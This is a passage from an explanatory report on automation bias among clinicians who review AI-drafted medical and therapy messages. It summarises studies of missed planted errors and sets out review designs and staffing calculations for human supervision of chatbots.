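| First-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 (−26.6 to −10.0) |

The scores appear to cover all six cases. If they do, the average understates the effect, because half of the second group's cases came with sound advice. If the whole loss fell on the other half, the reasoning score there was about 28 points lower, and lower still among the physicians who read the advice.

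The trial had no untrained group, so, as Sánchez points out, it shows that training did not prevent the effect, but not that training is useless. Untrained physicians might have done worse. A later trial has tested adding cues about the advice's accuracy to training. The original trial also had no group without AI. Because the first group received good advice, the 14-point difference combines the harm done by wrong advice with the loss of help from right advice.

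### Experience and wrong advice

In an earlier study, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. A supposed AI system, which was actually simulated, suggested a category for each image but generated no text. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The group sizes in the table come from RSNA's press release, *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

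| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the tool's suggestions were correct, and the veterans did better only when the suggestions were wrong. A clinic that compared its supervisors on a normal day, when nearly all of a tool's output is sound, might therefore see no difference between novices and veterans.

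Even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong. But there were only five of them, and each radiologist saw right and wrong suggestions on different images, so some of the difference in accuracy could be because the images with wrong suggestions were harder.

A smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, compared the same nine readers with and without AI as they looked for aneurysms, bulges in the brain's arteries, on 20 scans. The AI gave a false alarm on some scans. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both times. Experience seems to help, but the two studies differ on whether it can protect a reviewer completely, and both are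 too small to settle the question.

### Why reviewers miss faults

These experiments show how often experts miss wrong outputs more clearly than they show why. Researchers have proposed several mechanisms and have tested some much more directly than others.

A reviewer who reads a draft before forming her own view may start from its answer and adjust too little, which psychologists call anchoring. A physician who reads only the message about the sick child has to ask what could cause the symptoms. If she reads it next to a reply about a stomach virus, she may ask only whether a virus fits. It fits fairly well, because ketoacidosis also causes vomiting. Biro and colleagues listed two similar problems, confirmation bias and a failure to consider other diagnoses, among the possible reasons for the misses.

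The aneurysm study supports the general claim that a suggestion can pull judgement towards it, but does not show that anchoring is the cause. A reviewer may also reach her own answer and then give it up because she believes the tool knows better. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* offers some evidence of this. Radiology residents, who are doctors in specialist training, rated mammograms, saw an AI's output and could then revise their ratings. Their reasons for revising were split fairly evenly between having overlooked a finding, trusting the AI more than their own first judgement, and other or unclear reasons. Those who revised out of trust were deferring to the AI rather than anchoring on it, because they had already given an answer before seeing its output. Some of these revisions may have been improvements, and people do not always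 know why they change their minds.

Experts also defer in this way to other people. Sánchez describes an experiment by Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by about the same amount in both cases. A clinic that replaced its chatbot's drafts with drafts by a respected colleague might have much the same problem.

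Fluent wording is a popular explanation, but still largely a conjecture. The idea is that confident, well-written text makes an answer seem better supported than it is. Sánchez considers this plausible but found no direct test of it. A direct test would give reviewers the same wrong advice in polished and in clumsy prose, whereas the nearest studies changed more than the wording:

- In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, the format of a model's advice had a large effect on physicians' accuracy in radiology. Standard answers raised it by 5.0 percentage points and lists of possible diagnoses by 2.5, and neither gain was statistically significant. But a list also contains different information from a single answer.
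- In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians who saw a biased answer often kept their original diagnosis or chose a worse one. Showing them the model's reasoning did not reduce the effect. The estimate is extremely imprecise, however, with a confidence interval for the odds ratio that runs from about 7 to 6,921.

Wrong outputs don't have to be fluent to mislead experts. The supposed AI in the mammography experiment misled most of the radiologists with only a category and a coloured map of the image.

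The effect of omissions is better tested. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes from speech, says that omissions may be particularly hard to identify because the reviewer must recognise what is absent. Taib and colleagues (2026), whose eye-tracking study Sánchez reviews, tested a version of this problem in images. Ten British breast-screening readers interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI failed to mark, the median share that readers found fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The lack of a prompt apparently led readers to miss some cancers that they could have found unaided.

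Biro's simulation gives less support to this mechanism than it first seems to. Fifteen physicians failed to catch the overlooked ketoacidosis, but at least 13 also missed the misspelt medicine, which was on their screens. Four faults are too few to show whether omissions were harder to catch. The study was also small and used an unusually large share of AI errors.

Research on older kinds of automation suggests that reviewers become less careful when faults are rare. Biro and colleagues suggested that their physicians' vigilance declined because most of the drafts were sound, but their simulation could not test this, since every physician saw the same proportion of faulty drafts. Faults were also fairly common in these experiments, appearing in 22% of Biro's drafts, 30% of the later mammography suggestions and, for the group with altered advice, half of Qazi's cases. If rarity also makes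 reviewers of AI output less careful, a supervisor who sees one faulty message in a hundred may do worse than any of these doctors.

Fatigue is another plausible cause, but these experiments did not isolate it. Veeva's *Automation bias in physician LLM diagnostic reasoning*, a copy of the registry entry for Qazi's trial, mentions cognitive fatigue during long shifts and reduced vigilance in difficult cases. But the physicians in that trial had more than 12 minutes for each case and finished in 75 minutes, so they made their mistakes without a long shift. In the mammography experiment, average reading time fell over the session. The radiologists may have been getting tired, getting used to the software or coming to trust it.

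Sánchez adds a hypothesis about the effort that checking takes. A doctor can check a spot that software marks on an image by looking at it, but checking a proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. Therapy messages are often like diagnoses in this respect. To see what is wrong with telling a patient to leave the lift when his fear gets too strong, a psychologist has to think about how exposure therapy works and what this patient has already tried. She may not manage that in 20 seconds, even if she is rested and suspicious of the chatbot.

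### Where experts did better

Experts do catch some errors. *For the record* reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. These figures appear to be the share of notes that contained such an error. If so, review corrected about seven in eight of the faulty notes, whereas the physicians in Biro's study caught about a third of the errors.

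The tasks differ in ways that could explain much of the gap. Errors in the speech-recognition notes were common, so reviewers had reason to expect them. A doctor checking a note of her own words also knows what she said, and a misheard word often makes no sense in its sentence. A supervisor reading a chatbot's reply to a stranger has none of these advantages. No experiment has shown which advantage matters most, but the comparison suggests that review works better when the reviewer knows independently what the text should say.

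Doctors also seem less willing to use AI drafts in practice than Biro's simulation might suggest. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies of AI-drafted replies from 2023 to 2025. In the real-world pilots, clinicians used few of the drafts and nearly always had to edit those they used. This is evidence that doctors don't send whatever the software writes, but it is weaker evidence that they catch dangerous faults, since at least four of Biro's 20 physicians edited each faulty draft without removing the fault.

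Physicians can even reject advice that would have helped them. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez also reviews, 50 physicians worked through complex written cases with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, although the model alone scored 92%. Physicians would have scored much higher if they had adopted good answers from GPT-4. Some may have prompted it badly and received worse answers, and others may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. The trial did not measure which. The same supervisor can evidently accept some wrong drafts and rewrite some sound ones.

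The largest piece of contrary evidence comes from ordinary hospital work in China. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 2,069 patients who were about to see one of 111 specialists to three groups. One group first talked to a chatbot called PreA on their own, another did so with help from staff, and the third went straight to the specialist. PreA, which ran on a small OpenAI model of the GPT-4 generation, asked about symptoms and wrote the specialist a report with possible diagnoses and suggested tests.

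If the specialists had adopted PreA's suggestions wholesale, their notes on these patients should have differed from their notes on the others. Tao and colleagues found no detectable difference, overall or in the sections on medical history, examination, diagnosis, tests and treatment. A statistical classifier could hardly tell the two sets apart. They call this "compelling evidence against the direct adoption of LLM-generated content".

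The result is encouraging, but several features of the trial weaken it as evidence about supervision. The researchers had the specialists read the report on the patient's phone to prevent copying, and the specialists spent an average of 15 seconds on it. Many of the specialists' notes were partly blank, so when the researchers compared them with PreA's reports, roughly 24% to 31% of cases had no entry to compare, depending on the topic.

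Nobody planted errors in the reports either. Where the notes could be compared with PreA's reports, they rarely differed, as one would expect if PreA was usually right and the specialists usually reached the same conclusions themselves. If a specialist had made a serious mistake by following PreA in one of every hundred patients, a comparison of average notes would probably not have revealed it. So although the trial gives good reason to doubt that specialists copied the reports, it gives little information about whether they would have caught a bad one.

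### Teaching and social work

All of these results come from medicine. The nearest evidence from teaching is the LearnLM trial, which did not establish how many errors the tutors missed. Tutors may do better than Biro's physicians at catching arithmetic errors, since they can check a sum quickly. They may do no better at catching a hint that is correct but addresses the wrong misunderstanding, because they would have to work out what the pupil was thinking.

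Omissions could be especially serious in social work. Software might summarise a visit to a family and leave out a child's remark that nobody is at home at night. The social worker who made the visit may remember the remark and put it back, but her manager cannot, because she wasn't there. If the manager is the one who checks the summaries, the agency should also give her the recording or the original notes.

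### From planted errors to daily practice

When researchers plant errors, they know where every fault is and can count the ones that reviewers miss. In a working clinic, a fault that nobody notices usually goes unrecorded. Researchers can therefore use these experiments to show that competent, even specially trained, doctors let serious faults through under certain conditions, and to compare ways of reviewing.

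These experiments are much less useful for estimating how often experts approve wrong outputs in everyday practice. Some features of an experiment probably make reviewers look worse than they are. The patients are invented, so the physician has never met them and nobody's care depends on the answer. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised evidence uses static written cases, whereas a physician in a consultation can ask another question when something does not fit. Other features probably make reviewers look better. Reviewers know that researchers are watching, they see far more faults than usual, and they work for only an hour or two. Nobody knows which effect is stronger.

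Small samples add more uncertainty. If 13 of 20 physicians miss a fault, the 95% confidence interval for the share of such physicians who would miss it runs from about 43% to 82%. Detection rates also depend on how obvious researchers make the faults. A clinic can learn very little from the detection rate for misspelt medicine names about how often its experts would catch messages that encourage an eating disorder.

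Researchers also measure automation bias differently. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* recorded it only when a resident's answer matched the AI's wrong suggestion. Qazi's trial compared overall scores, which also fall when a physician makes an unrelated mistake. The cause of a wrong answer matters to a clinic that wants to improve its review, because teaching supervisors to distrust the tool will not help those who lack the knowledge to see the fault.

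Finally, the harm depends on both how often the tool is wrong and how often reviewers miss its errors. Suppose a practice sends 1,000 AI-drafted replies a month and its doctors miss two-thirds of the faulty ones. If 22% of the drafts were faulty, as in Biro's simulation, about 150 faulty replies would reach patients. If 1% were faulty, about seven would, or all ten if the doctors had grown so used to sound drafts that they no longer caught any faults. The practice cannot take either rate from a published experiment, but it can estimate its tool's error rate by auditing a sample of drafts, and its doctors' miss rate by placing known faults among the drafts they review.

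## Designing a review in which the expert forms an independent judgement

If a physician reads an AI tool's draft about a stomach virus before she has thought about the sick child, she may consider only whether a virus fits. A clinic can have her think about the child first by setting its review software to show her the patient's message, ask for a short note of her own assessment, and reveal the draft only after she has saved the note.

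### The steps and what they cost

The table sets out such a review for one chatbot message in the invented anxiety service. The times are guesses.

| Step | Time | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the patient's own words, with the relevant part of the record | 25 seconds | Indirect: reviewers seem to do better when they know independently what a text should say |
| 2. Note a provisional judgement | 15 seconds | Mixed results from two experiments on the order of judging |
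| 3. Read the tool's draft | 20 seconds | Part of any review |
| 4. Compare the draft with the note | 10 seconds | Indirect: physicians' edits can make good drafts worse |
| 5. Check a short list for omissions | 10 seconds | Indirect: reviewers often miss what is absent |
| 6. Approve, edit or replace the draft, or contact the patient | 5 seconds, plus any rewriting or call | Follows from the purpose of the review |
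| 7. Record the reason | 5 seconds | Mostly argument |

The full review takes 90 seconds per message, compared with 20 for a quick look at the draft. Reviewing the 180 messages that the filter holds each day would take four and a half hours instead of one, so the clinic may want to keep the full review for outputs that could do serious harm.

The provisional judgement can be a few words long, but it has to be specific enough for a draft to contradict it. For the patient who is afraid of lifts, a draft that tells him to step out at the next floor would contradict "stay in the lift until the fear drops" but not "be supportive".

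### Whether judging first helps

Orson Xu and colleagues compared the two orders in an August 2026 *Nature Medicine* study. Nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care physicians, used an AI tool that diagnosed skin conditions and explained its reasoning. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Xu's department at Columbia University (DBMI), reports that people deferred to the AI more when they saw its answer before forming their own view. Even physicians did so, especially when a language model's explanation came first. The article does not give the size of the effect. It also reports that physicians' accuracy held steady when the AI was wrong, so the extra deference may have done little harm in this task.

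In *From tool to teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) found no advantage in judging first. They had 70 American physicians work through up to six written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. In one group, 27 physicians saw the AI's analysis before answering. The other 43 wrote their own answers first, then saw the analysis and could revise. The physicians who saw the AI first scored 85% on average, and those who judged first scored 82%. The difference of 3.0 percentage points was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the physicians who saw the AI first scored significantly higher, by 8.9 points (1.1 to 16).

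This is a real objection to the procedure, but it depends on how good the AI was. GPT-4 alone averaged 87%, compared with 75% for physicians working without it, and the researchers had planted no errors. If the AI is usually better than the physician, deferring to it raises the physician's average score. But a supervisor has to catch the few outputs that are wrong, and deference makes her worse at that. Everett's trial does not show which order is better for catching those errors.

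Judging first also does not guarantee that experts will keep a better answer once they see the AI's. After the physicians in that group saw the AI's analysis, their scores for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases but fell in 12. Judging first took them 57 seconds longer per case, or 92 seconds excluding six participants who did not follow the instructions. That is little extra time for a case that takes more than ten minutes, but a lot for a chatbot message.

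The clinic should also keep the supervisor's note away from the tool until the tool has produced its draft. Everett and colleagues told their model to analyse each case independently of the physician's answers. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list still included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the model had received them, compared with 3% when it had not. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) describes a similar test with both expert and deliberately misleading input, and its title indicates that clinicians' input can make the recommendations better or worse. A psychologist who gives the chatbot her opinion and then asks it to check that opinion therefore learns little from its agreement.

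### A physician signs off g-AMIE's advice

A supervisor with an independent opinion can also make a good draft worse. The most detailed evidence comes from *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, July 2025), which reports a simulation of Google's system g-AMIE.

The system, built on Gemini 2.0 Flash, separates the interview from the advice. A chatbot asks the patient about symptoms and medical history, lists possible diagnoses, and asks more questions to choose between them. It then summarises the patient's answers and invites corrections. It must not offer a diagnosis or recommend treatment, and separate software checks every reply for such advice before the patient sees it. After the interview, the system writes a clinical note and a draft message to the patient with a diagnosis and next steps.

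A physician reviews the transcript, the note and the draft message later, when she has time. Her screen shows them side by side. She can edit the note and the message, then either send the message or ask for a follow-up consultation. Ten outpatient physicians helped design the screen.

In the simulation, actors played patients in 60 invented scenarios. Each scenario ran three times, once with each type of interviewer: g-AMIE, an early-career primary care physician, and a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Like g-AMIE, the human interviewers had to withhold advice. Twenty physicians with more experience then reviewed the notes and messages without knowing whether a person or software had written them, and 19 others judged the results.

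| Share of scenarios in which | g-AMIE | Early-career physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| the interviewer gave no individual medical advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| the leading diagnosis was correct, as scored by software | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| the reviewer accepted the message, sometimes after edits | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| the reviewer's edits did not improve diagnostic quality | 93.3% | 80.0% | 83.3% |

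Reviewers accepted g-AMIE's message in 56 of 60 scenarios (93.3%). Their edits improved the diagnosis in only four of the 60 and made it worse in 13 (21.7%). The independent judges considered that the reviewer had not edited the patient message appropriately in 43.3% of scenarios.

The acceptance rate is not evidence that the reviewers caught g-AMIE's mistakes. Its leading diagnosis was wrong in 11 scenarios, but the reviewers declined to send the message in only four, so they accepted the message in at least seven of those 11. Some of these messages may have been harmless, because the right diagnosis was often further down the list and the next step may have been a test that would reveal it.

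Vedadi and colleagues offer several explanations for the disappointing edits. The reviewers received general instructions but no training for this kind of review. They may also have had different readers in mind from the judges, since some edited the note for patients and others for colleagues or for billing. Many edits shortened g-AMIE's long notes, for instance by cutting the argument for a diagnosis, and a judge might well mark that down. g-AMIE's diagnoses also left less room for improvement than the human interviewers' did. Edits did improve some things, such as the follow-up recommendations, and a qualitative review found that the physicians consistently corrected statements that g-AMIE had invented.

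Review took about 60% as long as a full consultation by text, but the consultation time came from an earlier study, so the saving is somewhat uncertain. Reviewing g-AMIE's work took slightly longer than reviewing the human interviewers', probably because its notes were longer. The physicians also found the editing laborious.

The study has considerable limits, most of which are stated by its authors, who all declare that they are Alphabet employees. Actors played the patients, the scenarios were not representative of ordinary practice, and everyone communicated by text. The human interviewers were doing an unfamiliar task, so the comparison probably underestimates them. In interviews, reviewers complained that the screen gave them too few ways to contact the patient or arrange more urgent care. The authors expect better results from trained reviewers but have not tested this.

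The screen showed everything at once, so a physician could read g-AMIE's diagnosis before the patient's words, and nothing required her to write down her own view. The simulation therefore tests access to the evidence rather than independent judgement. But it does suggest that when the note and the draft differ, the supervisor should look for the reason in the patient's words, the record or a guideline before she changes anything. If she finds none and the difference is only one of taste, she should leave the draft alone.

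### A short list for omissions

Each g-AMIE scenario came with ten "red flag" symptoms that examiners considered important to ask about. On average, g-AMIE covered 64.2% of them, more than either group of human interviewers. Vedadi and colleagues point out that nobody expects a good clinician to ask about every one. But a reviewer who reads a clear, orderly note may not notice that the chatbot never asked about weight loss, for example, and the transcript cannot supply the missing answer.

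Specific questions make such gaps easier to find than a general instruction to look for anything missing. For the anxiety service, a list might contain four:

- Has the patient hinted at harming herself or someone else, and does the reply ask about it?
- Has she started, stopped or changed a medicine?
- Does her record contain anything that makes this advice unsuitable, such as an eating disorder?
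- Does she know what to do if she gets worse?

The clinic should choose the questions from its own audits and incident reports, and replace any that never help supervisors find a problem. A list of 20 would take too long and encourage supervisors to tick the boxes without thinking. Even a good list covers only the omissions somebody has anticipated, so the supervisor still needs the provisional judgement to catch the others.

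### A traffic light for each recommendation

Another approach is to warn the reviewer which outputs deserve suspicion. Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint posted in June 2026. Seventy-two physicians trained to use AI each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

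Physicians in the treatment group saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on standard medical tests, as a general warning that it makes mistakes. For each recommendation, they also saw a percentage and a coloured light based on the average rating from three language models of different families. The control group saw only the recommendations.

People may assume that all three raters were independent of ChatGPT. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's copy of the trial's registry entry, the researchers planned to use Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 itself, so only two of the three came from other companies. The plan set the colours as follows:

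- red if the average confidence was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy;
- orange if it was above that level but below 100%;
- green only if all three models were 100% confident.

Suppose ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 85%. Ratings of 70%, 80% and 90% (average 80%) produce a red light, and ratings of 90%, 95% and 100% (average 95%) produce an orange one. Even a green light came with a standard warning about relying on AI.

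The treatment group's diagnostic reasoning scores were 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). In the same team's earlier trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, wrong advice in half the cases lowered scores by 14 points. The cues may therefore recover about half of such a loss, although the two trials used different models and physicians. The confidence interval also includes gains too small to matter much.

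Because the physicians saw both cues together, the trial does not show whether the light helped or a general reminder would have done as well. The gain is also an average, so some of it may have come from physicians who rejected wrong advice and some from physicians who trusted sound advice more readily.

### When the light is wrong

A light can fail by turning red for a sound output or by failing to turn red for a faulty one. A false red mainly wastes the supervisor's time, though she may also rewrite some good drafts, and if she sees many false reds she will start to ignore red lights. A missed fault is more dangerous because the absence of a red light gives her a reason to look less closely. She may come to trust a light that has been right all week, and the ten correct suggestions at the start of the mammography experiment were meant to build trust in the same way.

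Invented figures can show how accurate a light would have to be. The clinic's filter sends a supervisor 25 faulty messages a day. Without a light, she catches 60% of them, or 15. Suppose that with a light she catches 80% of the faulty messages marked red but only 30% of those marked green, because she relaxes when she sees green.

- If the light turns red for 20 of the 25, she catches 16 of those and one or two of the other five, or about 17 or 18 in total.
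- If it turns red for only ten, she catches eight of those and four or five of the other 15, or about 12 or 13.

The clinic would do better without the light unless it turns red for more than 60% of the faulty messages.

The trial may make such a light look more accurate than it would be in practice. The researchers wrote the errors into ChatGPT's recommendations, so GPT-5.1 was rating mistakes that it had not made. In ordinary use it would rate its own mistakes, and whatever led it to a wrong answer may well also lead it to rate that answer as correct. Averaging its ratings with those of Claude and Gemini could correct for this, but not for errors that all three models share.

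The researchers planned to compare the effect across colours. Clinics most need a comparison between physicians who see a reassuring light on faulty advice and physicians who see the same advice without a light. Until someone makes that comparison, a light is best used to mark some outputs for extra attention, and a supervisor should not treat green as permission to skip a step. She should see the light only after she has written her note, because a colour can anchor her judgement just as a draft can.

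### Explanations, reasons, second reviewers and links

Having the tool generate explanations for its advice is a popular measure, but poorly supported by evidence. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and pictures showing what the AI had relied on did not remove this effect. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review about medical education, concludes that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and can sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. In Xu's study, a language model's explanations raised laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong.

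Experts can use an explanation better than laypeople because they can check it against what they know. Xu suggests that this is why physicians resisted wrong advice better than medical students did. An explanation may therefore help a supervisor at the comparison stage, when she already has her own view and wants to know why the draft differs. A clinic should not count an explanation as a safeguard in itself.

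The case for requiring a supervisor to give a reason when she agrees with a draft rests mostly on argument rather than evidence. If she has to give a reason whether she agrees or disagrees, approval is no longer the easier choice. But she can satisfy the rule by writing "clinically appropriate" 180 times a day. The reason should therefore mention something from the patient's message that the draft deals with, such as "four hours' sleep, reply covers sleep", because she cannot write that without having read at least part of the message.

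Adding a second reviewer is more promising, though expensive. Vedadi and colleagues cite radiology research in which having multiple readers improved accuracy and safety but added considerably to the mental workload. If two supervisors each catch 60% of faults and miss them independently, together they catch 84%, or 21 of the clinic's 25 faults instead of 15. In practice they will catch fewer, because the second psychologist is likely to miss the same plausible faults as the first. They will catch fewer still if the second can see that the first approved the message, so the software should hide the first verdict until both have decided.

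Two reviewers will also disagree about sound drafts, so the clinic needs a rule for handling disagreement. The g-AMIE team had three people label whether each of 1,309 turns from earlier AI conversations contained individual medical advice, and agreement was only 80%. ASHABot, a chatbot for community health workers in India, passes questions it cannot answer to nurse-midwives, who vote on a consensus answer. The specialists who checked AI-graded tests for Faas and colleagues wanted to exchange views with other reviewers. Such discussion is most useful after each reviewer has judged the draft alone.

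Linking each statement to its source makes checking easier. This may matter because, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. Having the transcript next to the note may have helped g-AMIE's reviewers correct details it had made up, although no experiment isolated that effect. A link doesn't help a supervisor who never opens it, and its presence may reassure her anyway. Links also can't point to what the tool left out. In one scenario, g-AMIE missed the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and therefore described an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. Even if every sentence of that reasoning had linked to the correct source, the links would not have led the supervisor to the missing pain.

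### One reply reviewed in two ways

Suppose a patient of the anxiety service is dreading a presentation on Thursday. Late on Tuesday she writes to the chatbot that she has slept four hours a night all week, that she is letting her team down, and that it would be easier for everyone if she just wasn't around. The chatbot drafts a reply, and the filter holds the draft for a psychologist.

The draft begins with thanks to the patient for being open and reassurance that many people sleep badly before a big event. It then sets out a written exercise, in which she lists what she fears will happen on Thursday with the evidence for and against it, and a breathing exercise for bedtime. All of this is ordinary cognitive behavioural therapy, but the draft includes no question about whether she has thought about harming herself.

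A psychologist who opens only the draft looks for something wrong and finds nothing. The tone is kind, the exercise suits the problem, and there is no advice about medicines. She changes "a big event" to "a presentation", which makes the reply more personal, and approves it after 20 seconds. The clinic's records show that she read and edited the reply, but she has sent a writing exercise to a patient who may have been hinting at suicide.

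Suppose the software shows the psychologist the patient's message before the draft. She stops at the words about not being around. They could mean that the patient wants to call in sick on Thursday, or that she is thinking about ending her life. The psychologist writes "ask directly about suicide tonight, then sleep" and saves the note. When the draft appears, she can see at once that it covers the sleep and the presentation but leaves out the question about suicide, which she had put first.

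She rejects the draft and phones the patient. She records that the draft did not ask about self-harm and notes the time of the call. The review has taken about 90 seconds, and the call may take half an hour. If the patient only meant that she wanted to stay at home on Thursday, the psychologist has spent that half hour on a false alarm, but missing a real risk of self-harm would be much worse.

Most of the other measures would have done little to help the psychologist who saw only the draft. An explanation would have covered why the breathing exercise helps with sleep, and links would have led to a therapy manual that supports it. A second reviewer with the same screen would probably have approved the draft too. The traffic light might have turned red if the rating models had received the patient's message and detected the hint, but there would have been no basis for a low rating if they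 had assessed only the draft's accuracy.

These steps can also fail. At the end of a long evening, the psychologist might read the patient's remark as a comment about the meeting and note only "poor sleep, fear of presenting". The draft would then match her note, which would make her more confident. Her remaining protection would be the first question on the list for omissions, which prompts her to reread the patient's message for a hint of self-harm.

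## Working out how much expert time supervision takes

A supervisor who reads the patient's words and history before the draft needs about 90 seconds for each chatbot message. A clinic can work out how many supervisors that requires:

reviewers on duty each day = (outputs per day × minutes per review ÷ 60) ÷ hours one person can review attentively

The invented anxiety service sends 3,600 messages a day.

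| Time per message | Review work a day | Reviewers at six attentive hours each |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds, draft only | 20 hours | 4 |
| 90 seconds, with the patient's words and history | 90 hours | 15 |

The assumption that a person can review attentively for six hours is probably generous when 99 in 100 messages are sound. If the limit is four hours, the clinic needs five reviewers for the quick review or 23 for the full one.

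These numbers are minimums. Patients write at weekends too, so if reviewers work five days a week, the clinic must employ 21 people to have 15 on duty, before allowing for holidays and sickness. Messages also arrive unevenly. If half of them come between six and ten in the evening, the full review requires 45 hours of work in those four hours, so 12 reviewers must work at once. The tutors who supervised LearnLM changed about a quarter of its drafts. If the clinic's supervisors did the same and each change took a minute, corrections would add another 15 hours of work a day.

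### When review takes longer than therapy

Each patient gets 84 messages a week. If supervisors spend 90 seconds reviewing each message, they spend 126 minutes a week on each patient, more than twice as long as a weekly hour of therapy. At 20 seconds a message, they spend 28 minutes. Supervision takes as much expert time as the weekly hour of therapy at about 43 seconds a message. If careful review takes longer than that, the clinic would use less of its psychologists' time by having them treat the patients themselves.

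The patients would then see a person once a week instead of having a chatbot at any hour, and some would prefer the chatbot. But the clinic could no longer justify the chatbot by saying that psychologists are scarce. Supervision takes less expert time when one review covers a whole conversation. For example, physicians reviewing g-AMIE's notes needed about 60% of the time a full consultation takes.

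### What a supervisor can do in 20 seconds

*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) uses a set of 300 real exchanges in which patients' messages averaged 69 words and clinicians' replies averaged 55. At 240 words a minute, a common reading speed for adults, the message takes 17 seconds to read and the reply 14, or 31 seconds in total. A supervisor who has 20 seconds can read the reply but not the patient's message as well. She can still catch a misspelt medicine, but her review is nominal for any fault she could find only by comparing the reply with the message.

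Checking against a longer history takes longer still. In *CARE* (2026), three clinicians, all co-authors, compared AI-written medical summaries with their sources, marked omissions and edited the summaries. They took about 11 minutes per summary, or roughly eight seconds per sentence of the source. Software that flagged possible omissions and inventions barely changed the time. At that pace, a supervisor could check eight sentences of history and read a short draft in just under 90 seconds. A history of 30 sentences would take her about four minutes.

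The clinic should therefore time a few dozen careful reviews and put the result into the formula. If a manager instead works out the review time from the staff available, four reviewers will have 24 seconds for each message. The rota will look adequate, but that is too little time to read what the patients wrote.

### Measured times for AI-drafted replies

Most of the measured times come from doctors who answer patients' messages using AI drafts. These doctors can ignore a draft and write their own reply, whereas someone who approves a chatbot's messages before delivery has to deal with every one.

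In a 2023 pilot at Stanford, 162 clinicians used about 20% of GPT-4's drafts, and the time they spent reading and replying did not change. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025), which includes the pilot, also reports lower scores for workload and exhaustion among the clinicians surveyed. Feeling less burdened is therefore not evidence that clinicians have spare hours. In another live study in the review, clinicians used only 2.6% of drafts with few or no edits.

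Later studies timed the work in more detail. At the University of California San Diego, Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues (2024) gave 52 physicians access to drafts, starting on randomly assigned dates, and compared them with 70 others. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* reports that reading time rose by an estimated 21.8% (95% confidence interval 5.2 to 41.0), while time spent replying did not change significantly. Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, analysed 919 replies that clinicians at a Dutch university hospital sent in 2024. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 health care workers in New York, and NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*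 gives the response times from that study. The table shows medians.

| What researchers timed | Without a draft | With a draft |
|---|---|---|
| Reading before replying, San Diego | 25 to 26 seconds | 31 to 32 seconds |
| Reading before replying, Netherlands | 34 seconds | 53 seconds |
| Whole reply, Netherlands | 157 seconds | 153 seconds |
| Whole reply, New York | 355 seconds | 331 seconds |

The Dutch and New York clinicians chose when to use a draft, so they may have used drafts for easier messages. The Dutch reading time is still a useful check on the invented clinic's figures. Reading 3,600 messages a day at 53 seconds each would take 53 hours and need nine reviewers, before any editing. Reading times varied widely, with the middle half between 32 and 107 seconds.

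The New York system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that staff never answered. A clinic estimating its workload should therefore count every output that someone has to look at, even if nobody uses it.

Better drafts may not shorten the review much. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians reviewed AI drafts for 24 cases. They rated the drafts about as good as their own writing but noticed no significant time saving, because they were still responsible for the result and had to verify everything.

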